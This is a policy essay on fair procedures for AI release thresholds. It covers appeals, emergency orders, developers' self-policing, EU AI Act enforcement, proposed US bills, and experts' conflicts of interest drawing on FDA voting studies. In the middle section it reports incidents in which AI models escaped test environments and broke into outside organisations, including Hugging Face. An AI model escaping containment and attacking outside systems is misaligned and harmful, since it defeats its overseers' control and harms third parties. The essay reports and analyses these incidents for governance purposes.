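More rights of appeal would also bring more delay. If a developer could release its model while appealing against a refusal, it would gain from appealing even with a hopeless case. A refusal should therefore normally stand until the appeal is over. If any appeal against a permission halted the release, a company could hold up every competitor's product by appealing.

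Waiting can also lead to deaths. If the invented model would save 24 lives a year, a 30-day pause would mean about two more deaths, as many as the release is expected to cause in a year. An automatic pause makes most sense for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them. For other models, an appeal panel can allow the release and order a withdrawal later, though this is still risky because an attacker may need only a few days.

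Deadlines and page limits keep disputes short, and the EU's limits of 21 days and 50 pages show that a regulator can impose both. A panel that decided only factual questions, such as how much a model helps an attacker, could work faster than a court hearing every possible complaint. But a deadline that is too short favours whoever already has the evidence and staff, usually the developer.

The objection that appeals favour the rich is harder to answer. A rich developer can pay lawyers and experts for years, and a regulator worried about the expense may settle for a weaker limit. But abolishing appeals would not remove that advantage, because the developer could still press its case in private meetings, without facing an opponent or having to produce evidence that others could check.

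Giving the other side a right to appeal, and the money to use it, would help more. A public advocate could challenge lax decisions on behalf of people at risk, including those abroad and those not yet born. A levy on developers could fund the advocate's office, as long as developers had no say in who ran it. The advocate would need to see confidential evidence, perhaps on the terms the EU already gives a developer's outside experts.

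Existing law offers simpler procedures. In Britain, government-approved consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the competition regulator must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. EU environmental law goes further by letting qualifying campaign groups ask an EU institution to reconsider certain decisions and go to court if the answer does not satisfy them. Either model could cover AI thresholds without requiring a campaign group to prove that it is the likely victim of a catastrophe.

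Emergency orders need a different safeguard, because the regulator has to act before it hears anyone. A statute could make each order lapse after 14 days unless the regulator gives the developer written reasons and an independent panel confirms the order. Under that rule, Commerce could still have suspended Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but the order would have expired on 26 June unless the panel had confirmed it.

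## Who enforces the thresholds and the rules for setting them?

If an emergency order lapses unless an independent panel confirms it, it binds the regulator as well as the developer. People call both constraints enforcement, but fining a company that releases a forbidden model enforces the threshold, while making the regulator justify its order enforces the procedure. Daniels and Sabin's condition requires only that the procedure be enforced.

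In health care, decisions need less enforcing because an insurer that decides not to cover a drug doesn't pay for it. But the patient needs someone who can make the insurer explain its decision and consider her evidence. A regulator of frontier AI doesn't own the models, so its threshold has no effect until a developer complies. AI therefore needs enforcement of both the thresholds and the rules for setting them.

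### A strict threshold and a toothless one

Suppose a minister meets three developers in private and decides that no release may add more than a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a particular disaster. The minister never explains the figure, hears no objections and fines any company that exceeds it. Every developer complies, so enforcement works, but the minister has given neither the companies nor the people at risk a reason to accept the threshold. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had a similar defect. The company obeyed within hours, but the government had published no standard.

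Now suppose a public panel sets the same figure after open hearings, publishes its reasons and hears appeals, and a court makes sure it follows its own rules. The panel can't penalise anyone, so a developer can still release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points, 200 times the limit. If that happens, the fair procedure has not made the people at risk any safer.

Weak enforcement of a threshold can also damage its legitimacy. A developer that obeys the panel may lose customers to one that doesn't, and it can reasonably object to a cost that its rivals avoid.

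### How developers police themselves

When a developer writes its own threshold, the people who set it also have to obey it. Enforcement of both the threshold and the rules for setting it then depends on the company's internal rules.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the leaders, and the board can reverse their decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same advisory group and leaders.

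Under the policy that Anthropic followed until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decided together. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they had decided. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures. This is roughly what Daniels and Sabin mean by enforcing a procedure, although Anthropic commissioned the reviewer and did not have to act on the findings.

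Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, company councils, including one on the safety of advanced AI, approve the company's response. None of these three frameworks gives an outsider the power to overrule the company.

The companies have used their freedom to change the rules. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behaviour. At the highest of its four risk levels, a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI would not release a model that remained at either of the top two levels with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI explained that the framework should cover only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as its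 limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

OpenAI's reason is public and relevant, and a fair-minded person could accept it. They could also object that an election result is hard to reverse. But nobody outside OpenAI could make the company respond to that objection, and the limit would have bound the same leaders who removed it.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to stop from stealing a model, eight days before it released the first model that needed those measures. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that outside observers saw the revision as weakening several commitments and that no external body could object or demand a justification. The February 2026 rewrite went further by withdrawing Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally.

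The rules should allow some changes to thresholds, because the first ones were guesses about technology that did not exist yet. Rost suggests borrowing from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets a company that sells a medical device containing AI agree in advance on the changes it may make later without a new review. Any other change goes back to the FDA. Under a similar arrangement for AI thresholds, a developer could tighten a limit or improve a test on its own, but would need outside approval to loosen a limit or drop a category of harm.

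### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the evaluation can include access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

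The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

If a developer under investigation offers to take particular safety measures, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the case. The developer could then no longer withdraw the offer by rewriting a policy.

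EU rules largely let developers decide in their own frameworks how much risk is tolerable, so the Commission can more easily punish a company for assessing its risks badly than for accepting too much risk.

### Whether the law covers a laboratory test

The first cases involve models that escaped from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three outside organisations.

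Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests to developers dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

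By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has the power to act. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. On this reading, a company cannot break the Act by carelessly testing a model it has not yet released.

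People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act partly supports this argument, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing, selling or using them. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "developing" would have little effect. The lawyers can respond that these duties apply to companies that put models on the market, so they may never cover a model that stays in the laboratory.

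The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside the laboratory. Neither company planned for its model to escape, but the Commission could argue that the exclusion applies because Hugging Face's computers are real-world systems. The EU's judges may have to decide whether a test that goes wrong in this way loses the exemption.

The answer matters beyond these two companies. A release threshold cannot prevent harm from a model that escapes before anyone decides whether to release it. If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Act will leave that danger largely to developers' internal rules.

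### Three bills and a leaked draft

The United States has no equivalent law, but its government already controls releases in practice. In October, Conner described an unpublished federal framework as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Members of Congress had the same problem with the June order. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked the responsible department what standards and "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied.

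Three bills would give the government's power a basis in statute. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Anthropic has also been circulating its own draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it in October.

| Proposal | Who decides | What must be shown before a block | Who reviews the decision |
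|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The Commerce Department, relying on independent verification organisations | That the model is dangerous, without a binding federal safety standard to measure it against | A court, if the developer sues |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce Department, relying on independent verification organisations | Nothing, because no model may be released without approval | A court, if the developer sues |
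| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside the companies | That the model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | A court, if the developer sues |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Judges decide before the block, and higher courts can hear an appeal |

The last column assumes that ordinary US administrative law would apply to the three bills. That would allow fuller review than is available for the June order, unless Congress narrowed review in the final text.

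The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is uncertain. In the invented case, the yearly chance of disaster after the release could be from 0.15% to 1%. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator despite that range, and a regulator that remained unsure could withhold approval. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent. It would probably fail, since the central estimate is one disaster in about 333 years. An imminence test suits an attack already under way but works badly for a small yearly chance of a very large harm.

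Anthropic can argue that a court is more independent than a commerce secretary, and the June order shows why a developer might want a judge involved before it loses a product. Speaking to AFP, its spokesperson instead emphasised the draft's requirements for testing, public transparency, independent evaluation and strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage overriding some state laws.

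The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so the bill covers the stage at which the models in the European cases escaped. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to take effect.

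A power to block models also depends on having enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a blueprint for federal testing would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are roughly five frontier developers to cover. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on outside verification organisations instead.

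The bills also differ in how much they would constrain the regulator. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a new under secretary of commerce to publish draft rules and invite comments before adopting them. This is a modest form of procedural enforcement, because a court can cancel a rule if the agency skips the consultation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the under secretary had 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and rules for licensing the verification organisations.

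None of the proposals was law on 4 December 2026. Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and its three sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This Congress ends in early January, and members will have to reintroduce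 any bill that has not passed by then.

### Grading the arrangements

In April 2026, Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. The six included international nuclear inspection as an analogy. Using public documents, Rost rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements from political theory. Legitimacy meant justifying decisions to the people bound by them in terms they could reasonably accept. Accountability meant that outsiders can see what the responsible body does, that the body must explain itself to a competent forum, and that the forum can impose consequences.

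| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained |
| FDA regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing |

The FDA scored well on accountability because it publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and can recall a device. The AI Act has the clearest democratic authority of the six, but Rost marked it down on legitimacy, partly because engineers in standards bodies, who lack legislators' democratic authority, have to turn the law's words, such as "fairness", into technical specifications.

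The study has substantial limits, most of which Rost acknowledges. One person devised the framework, chose the cases and assigned every rating, and no independent analyst repeated the work. Rost also heads an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. The ratings describe how arrangements are designed more than how they perform.

Six cases are also too few to explain the results. Rost suspects that oversight becomes harder as AI becomes more capable. Ordered from the least to the most capable AI they cover, the five arrangements other than the nuclear analogy have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 requirements rated strained or failing. But this pattern depends heavily on the voluntary commitments, which combine the most capable models with the weakest institutions, so the models' abilities may have little to do with it.

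The failing grade for legitimacy is less informative than it looks. Rost asks whether an arrangement offers justifications that people could accept, which a private company could in principle do. But an arrangement fails if it lacks democratic authorisation and leaves decisions to private actors who do not answer to the people affected, which is true of voluntary commitments almost by definition. Daniels and Sabin applied their conditions to private insurers, and would not fail a company for being private.

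The accountability grade is more useful because it depends on facts that can change. Rost wrote that developers reported on themselves without external verification, but that is now too broad because METR has since assessed Anthropic. The grade would probably still be the same, because METR can criticise a developer but cannot impose consequences on it.

### Can voluntary rules be enough?

Daniels and Sabin allow "voluntary or public regulation" to enforce the procedure. Voluntary regulation has the advantage that developers can write rules faster than a legislature can and revise them when a test stops working. Despite the failing grades, Rost credits the leading developers with building more safety infrastructure than any law required.

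In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) welcomed developers' recent promises of transparency but argued that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for binding standards set by the government and for compulsory, independent audits. These organisations campaign for regulation, but the summer's incidents support their point, since the AI Office found that what the companies gave it voluntarily was not enough.

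Voluntary promises can have some legal force. A company that advertises a safety policy and ignores it may face claims that it deceived its customers and, if it sells shares to the public, claims from investors. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. If companies can be sued for breaking specific promises but not vague ones, they have a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 reduces this problem by holding large developers to their published frameworks, though developers can still rewrite them.

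A voluntary rule could meet Daniels and Sabin's condition if the developer gave up the power to change it alone. The developer could sign a contract that lets an independent body delay a release if the developer has not published its reasons or answered an appeal. It could also agree to give 90 days' notice before loosening a threshold, and to pay a penalty if it broke the agreement. The developer then could not leave the arrangement as soon as a threshold became expensive to meet.

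Even a contract like that would bind only the developers who signed it. Competition discourages signing, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for no longer promising to pause alone. The people at risk need every developer to be bound, including the least careful, and only public regulation can do that reliably. Voluntary rules are still worth having while legislators debate, if someone independent checks whether companies follow them. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. These auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but they have a financial reason to please the company that hires them.

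## What counts as a conflict of interest for an AI expert?

An auditor that relies on a developer for its fees has a conflict of interest, even if all its reports are honest. Experts who estimate a model's risks or advise a regulator on a threshold can have one too. Medical ethicists have worked out the idea in the most detail, because drug companies have close ties to many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products.

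### The definition from medicine

Dennis Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, defined a conflict of interest as conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. In a 2009 report, the US Institute of Medicine adjusted this definition to require only circumstances that create a risk of undue influence (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*). An expert can therefore have a conflict even if most people in her position would judge fairly.

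The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve. For a doctor it is usually the patient's welfare, and for an expert advising on a risk threshold it is a sound judgement about the danger to the public. The secondary interest may be money, promotion, fame or a favour to a friend. Most such interests are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary one. Conflict policies focus on money because officials can measure it and write fair rules about it, not because it corrupts people more than ambition does.

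A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation, bias is a fault in their judgement, and misconduct is something they do wrong. Suppose an expert owns shares in the developer and estimates that the invented release would raise the yearly chance of disaster to 0.3%. Her shares give her a conflict whatever she estimates. If they led her, perhaps without her noticing, to say 0.3% when the evidence supported 0.5%, she was also biased. If she hid test results that supported 0.5%, she committed misconduct. An expert with no ties to the developer can also be biased or dishonest.

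People with a conflict often say that they would never let money sway them, and ask to be judged by their work. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, replies that outsiders can rarely establish an expert's motives, which she may not fully know herself, and that seriously trying to would invade many people's privacy. Most people who depend on her work can't check it, and those who can may do so too late to prevent harm. This reply is especially strong for frontier AI because developers keep much of the evidence secret.

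### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

Many policies distinguish between actual, potential and perceived conflicts. In common usage, an expert has an actual conflict if she owns shares in the company whose model she is judging. Her conflict is potential if her panel may judge that company's model next year. It is only perceived if people suspect her because of shares she has already sold. The World Medical Association (2009) accepts that acknowledging a potential or perceived conflict may sometimes be enough, while other cases need specific steps to resolve them.

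Thompson and the Institute of Medicine object to distinguishing actual from perceived conflicts. The distinction suggests that a conflict is not real until someone shows that the expert gave in to it, and by then the problem is malpractice or bribery. A loose category of perceived conflicts also lets badly informed critics cast doubt on people who have done nothing questionable. Thompson and the Institute would instead judge every conflict by what a reasonable person would suspect from the available facts, without knowing the expert's motives.

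They prefer to ask how severe a conflict is. Undue influence is more likely if the secondary interest is large compared with a normal income in the profession, if the relationship is long or close, and if the expert has a lot of discretion. The possible harm is more serious if the judgement affects many people and nobody independent reviews it. By these standards, a conflict is a particular concern when an expert estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe, because she has no settled method to follow and secrecy may prevent others from reviewing her figures. A consultancy that would hardly matter for someone measuring a model's electricity use could matter a great deal for her.

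### Which ties a declaration form would miss

An ordinary declaration form might ask experts to list their paid work, research grants and shareholdings over the past three years. The table lists the main ties to developers in rough order of strength. The order can vary, since a grant that funds a whole laboratory may matter more than a handful of shares.

| Tie | How it could influence advice | Would the form reveal it? |
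|---|---|---|
| Employment | The developer pays the expert and can dismiss her | Yes, unless she left more than three years ago |
| Shares and options | A strict threshold could make her poorer | Shares yes, options only if the form mentions them |
| Consultancy | She earns fees and may want more work | Yes |
| Family ties | Her household could lose a salary or an investment | Only if the form asks about relatives |
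| Research grants | The developer pays for her staff and projects | Yes |
| Hopes of a future job | She has a reason not to offend a likely employer | No |
| Free computing or model access | Her research may stop if the developer withdraws it | Probably not, because she receives no money |
| Funding from a donor who holds shares in a developer | Her advice could cost the donor money | No, because the form asks about her shares and not the donor's |

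Some research depends on free access to companies' models, which is easy to overlook as a tie because it looks like a research tool rather than a payment. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) argues that the growing need for data and computing power makes research on language processing depend on companies, which leaves universities vulnerable. METR's free use of Anthropic's models is the same kind of tie.

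A donor's investments are even harder to see. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that works on AI policy, received $97 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. That was almost all of CSET's funding. The foundation's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. A CSET researcher could have filled in the form completely and honestly without mentioning Anthropic. This doesn't show that Moskovitz wanted research that favoured the company, but a regulator would need to know about the connection to ask whether he did.

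Hopes of a future job leave no record until someone applies or receives an offer. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted more than 100 former senior officials at AI companies in August 2026. The watchdog group counted chipmakers, consultancies and investment firms as AI companies, so the total does not show how many officials joined frontier developers. It also does not show what any of them hoped for while in office, but it suggests that an official who regulates AI can reasonably see the industry as a possible employer.

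### Where the experts work

Of the people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, about 63% took jobs in industry and 32% in universities, according to *The 2026 AI Index Report* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The number of new doctorates had risen 22% in two years, and all the growth went to universities.

A regulator can find plenty of AI experts outside the companies, but far fewer who know from experience how a frontier model was made. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 68% of AI publications in 2024 to universities and only 11% to industry. Industry's share of the year's 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But companies working alone built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities working alone built one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code.

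Companies also influence safety research more than their number of papers suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate laboratories dominated citations in research on the safety and reliability of generative AI. It also noted that academic experts constantly move to those laboratories and back.

The proportion of researchers with ties depends heavily on what counts as a tie. Bosten and Kleinberg counted affiliations in 58,687 papers on language processing published since 2000. Nearly 28% had at least one author from industry, as did more than a third of those published in 2024. Fewer than 3% came entirely from companies, so most papers with an industry author were collaborations with academics. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead looked for funding in the acknowledgements of papers from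 ten leading AI conferences. Industry funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51%. They treat their figures as a lower bound, because authors do not always acknowledge a funder. They also cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. A paper's acknowledgements may not reveal money that an author received from a company for other work.

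### How often researchers disclose their ties

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured disclosure in detail in social media research, where some of the companies involved also build AI. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, they took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for authors who had worked for, received funding from or collaborated with staff of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted ties recent enough to fall within the journals' disclosure periods, which range from three to five years.

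About 49% of the papers had such a tie, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The true figures may be higher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public records had shown only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. However, the most common tie was past collaboration, and writing a paper with a Google employee is a much weaker tie than taking a salary from Google.

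Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of support. But authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. If the same pattern holds in AI, a regulator that invites the best-known researchers will get a panel full of conflicted experts, even though most of the field has no conflicts. Less prominent researchers may lack experience with frontier models, but they could still judge whether a developer's tests support its conclusions.

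Some gaps in disclosure come from misunderstanding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes authors who disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests, probably because they thought the funding had not affected their choices. Institutions often leave the term unclear. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* found that only 19 of the 54 manuals for writing medical guidelines that required or discussed disclosure defined a conflict of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main association for language-processing research did not require authors to make a conflict statement. A form that asks "who has paid you, and who gives you computing power?" will work better than one that asks experts whether they have a conflict.

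### Whether a public stand is a conflict

An expert with no tie to a developer may still have taken a strong public position, for example by warning for years that AI could cause a catastrophe or by campaigning against regulating it. Medical writers mostly think such commitments can be conflicts. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* found support for counting non-financial interests in 198 of 206 articles. Examples in those articles included devotion to a school of thought and earlier public statements on the subject. The American Academy of Family Physicians mentions intellectual interests in its definition of a conflict of interest.

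The case for counting public positions as conflicts of interest is that experts can lose face by changing their minds. A scientist known for her warnings would lose face if she approved the hypothetical release, and so would one who had called the warnings absurd if he opposed it. The standard definition already counts fame and career advancement as secondary interests. *Understanding “interests”* also cites growing evidence that non-financial interests can cause problems for doctors and researchers, though these interests have been studied less than financial ones.

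Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that counting nonfinancial interests as conflicts makes the term too broad to be useful, because every scientist has beliefs. They suggest three differences between financial and nonfinancial interests. First, an expert can sell her shares but can't get rid of her training or experience. Second, company money tends to favour the company, while a scientist who wants fame can seek it on either side of a debate. Third, a sponsor can spread one view through a whole field by funding many researchers, while one person's beliefs mainly affect her own work.

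These differences are less clear in AI than Bero and Grundy suggest. Anyone can predict how a campaigner for a complete ban will vote on a release. A foundation that funds only researchers who fear catastrophe, or only those who dismiss it, can also spread one view through a field. But a regulator can deal with both problems without treating belief as a conflict, by choosing other members who disagree with the campaigner and by asking about the foundation's money.

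The better argument for balance is that a considered view about AI risk is part of the expertise the panel needs. Excluding everyone with a known view would leave a regulator with people who had not studied the question or had kept quiet about their conclusions. It could also bias the panel unintentionally. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of experts the FDA had excluded from decisions for "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the FDA had excluded nobody for supporting a product. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it excluded people who had warned about catastrophe and treated quiet optimists as neutral.

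Bero and Grundy illustrate the alternative with a panel that awards research grants. Candidates write a short account of their background and views, and the organisers change the membership if one position is over-represented. The panel later publishes a summary of those views. It handles financial conflicts separately. The chair has none, fewer than half the members have one, and those members leave the room when their conflict is relevant.

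Balance is difficult to judge in AI because experts' opinions tend to differ by employer. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a frontier company took seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research. One participant called scepticism part of academic culture, and participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often left universities to join them. More sceptical participants thought the companies exaggerated to impress investors. A panel that excludes developers' staff because of their salaries will therefore also lose many people who expect rapid progress. To represent that view, it has to find people elsewhere who hold it.

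An expert who has promised to vote for or against a particular release before seeing the evidence has prejudged the question, and a regulator can reasonably exclude her from that decision. Balancing her with an expert from the other side is the wrong remedy.

### Four candidates for a panel

Suppose a regulator wants advice on whether to allow the invented release, and four people apply to join the panel.

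An expert who left the developer two years ago but still owns $2 million of its shares has a severe financial conflict, even if she knows more about the model than anyone else on the panel. If the regulator refused to approve the model and the share price fell by 5%, she would lose $100,000. She would also have a conflict when reviewing a rival's model, since she could profit if the regulator blocked it. Selling the shares would remove her financial stake but not her loyalty to former colleagues.

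A professor who has never taken money from the developer also has a conflict if it gives his laboratory free use of its models, worth $200,000 a year. The three-year form would probably not reveal this conflict. Its severity depends on the terms of access. If the developer can end the arrangement at any time and his students' projects depend on it, he has a strong reason not to anger the company. The conflict is much weaker if an independent body allocates access and the developer cannot withdraw it because of his advice.

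The third candidate works for a charity that gets 80% of its budget from an investor in the developer. She owns no shares, but a decision that hurts the developer could hurt the person who pays for her job. This is an indirect conflict, and its severity depends on how much the investor still owns and whether he can influence the charity's research or cut its funding at short notice. The conflict would be slight if he had already given the charity ten years of funding with no conditions. Her declaration of interests is little use unless it covers the charity's main donors and their investments.

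The last candidate volunteers for a group that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. She has no financial tie to a developer, a rival or the group. Her views alone are not a conflict of interest, so the regulator should record them and make sure that other members disagree with her. If the group paid her a salary, she would need to declare it, because she could lose it by changing her mind. The regulator should treat an unpaid campaigner against AI regulation the same way, but a lobbyist paid by developers has a financial conflict.

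## Do ties to developers change expert advice, and does disclosure help?

An expert with $2 million of a developer's shares has a conflict of interest, but she might give the same advice without the shares. No study appears to have measured whether ties to developers change what experts advise on AI risk thresholds. The closest evidence comes from the FDA, which asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs. Committee members hear the same evidence, vote on the record and declare their ties to drug companies, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted on the same drug.

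### Votes on new drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) studied the transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one adviser declared a tie, most often a consultancy or an investment. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. At these, members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than other members at the same meeting, so if 50 out of 100 members without ties supported a drug, about 55 out of 100 with ties would. Excluding the members with ties would not have changed the result at any of these meetings.

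Members with ties to a competitor of the company seeking approval (the sponsor) were 20% more likely to support the sponsor's drug, even though approval would seem to hurt the company that paid them. Members with ties to the sponsor were less likely to support it, but that figure came from only 11 meetings and could easily be due to chance. The FDA argued that advisers with ties tended to vote against their financial interests, and commissioned a second study.

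*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the data to 172 votes up to early 2008. Members with any tie were 7% more likely to vote for the product, a difference that could be due to chance. Ackerley and colleagues found no evidence that ties increased votes in favour of the companies concerned.

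The estimates of 10% and 7% are close. The dispute was largely about which votes help a company, and both sides had a stake in it. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure of members' interests, and the FDA had its own rules to defend. In the larger sample, leaving out the members with ties changed 7 of 139 results. Six changes created or broke a deadlock. The seventh reversed a 9–6 vote that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for young children with no history of wheezing.

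*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. It also separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Having ties only to the sponsor multiplied the odds of a vote in its favour by 1.49. For a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way, that raises the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to about 60%. Serving on an advisory board for the sponsor alone multiplied the odds by almost five, which would raise the same member's chance to about 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

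The last result is less reassuring for AI risk thresholds than for drugs. When two drug companies compete, money from both may pull an expert in opposite directions. A risk threshold binds every developer, so an expert who consults for several of them may have even more reason to want a loose one. The finding applies better to a decision about a single model, where a competitor might gain from a refusal.

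### Why later studies disagree

Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*, found no significant link between members' ties and their votes at 34 meetings on gastrointestinal drugs. But only 33 of the 476 votes came from members with ties to the sponsor. The estimated effect of ties ranged from roughly halving the odds to more than doubling them, a range that includes Pham-Kanter's figure of 1.49.

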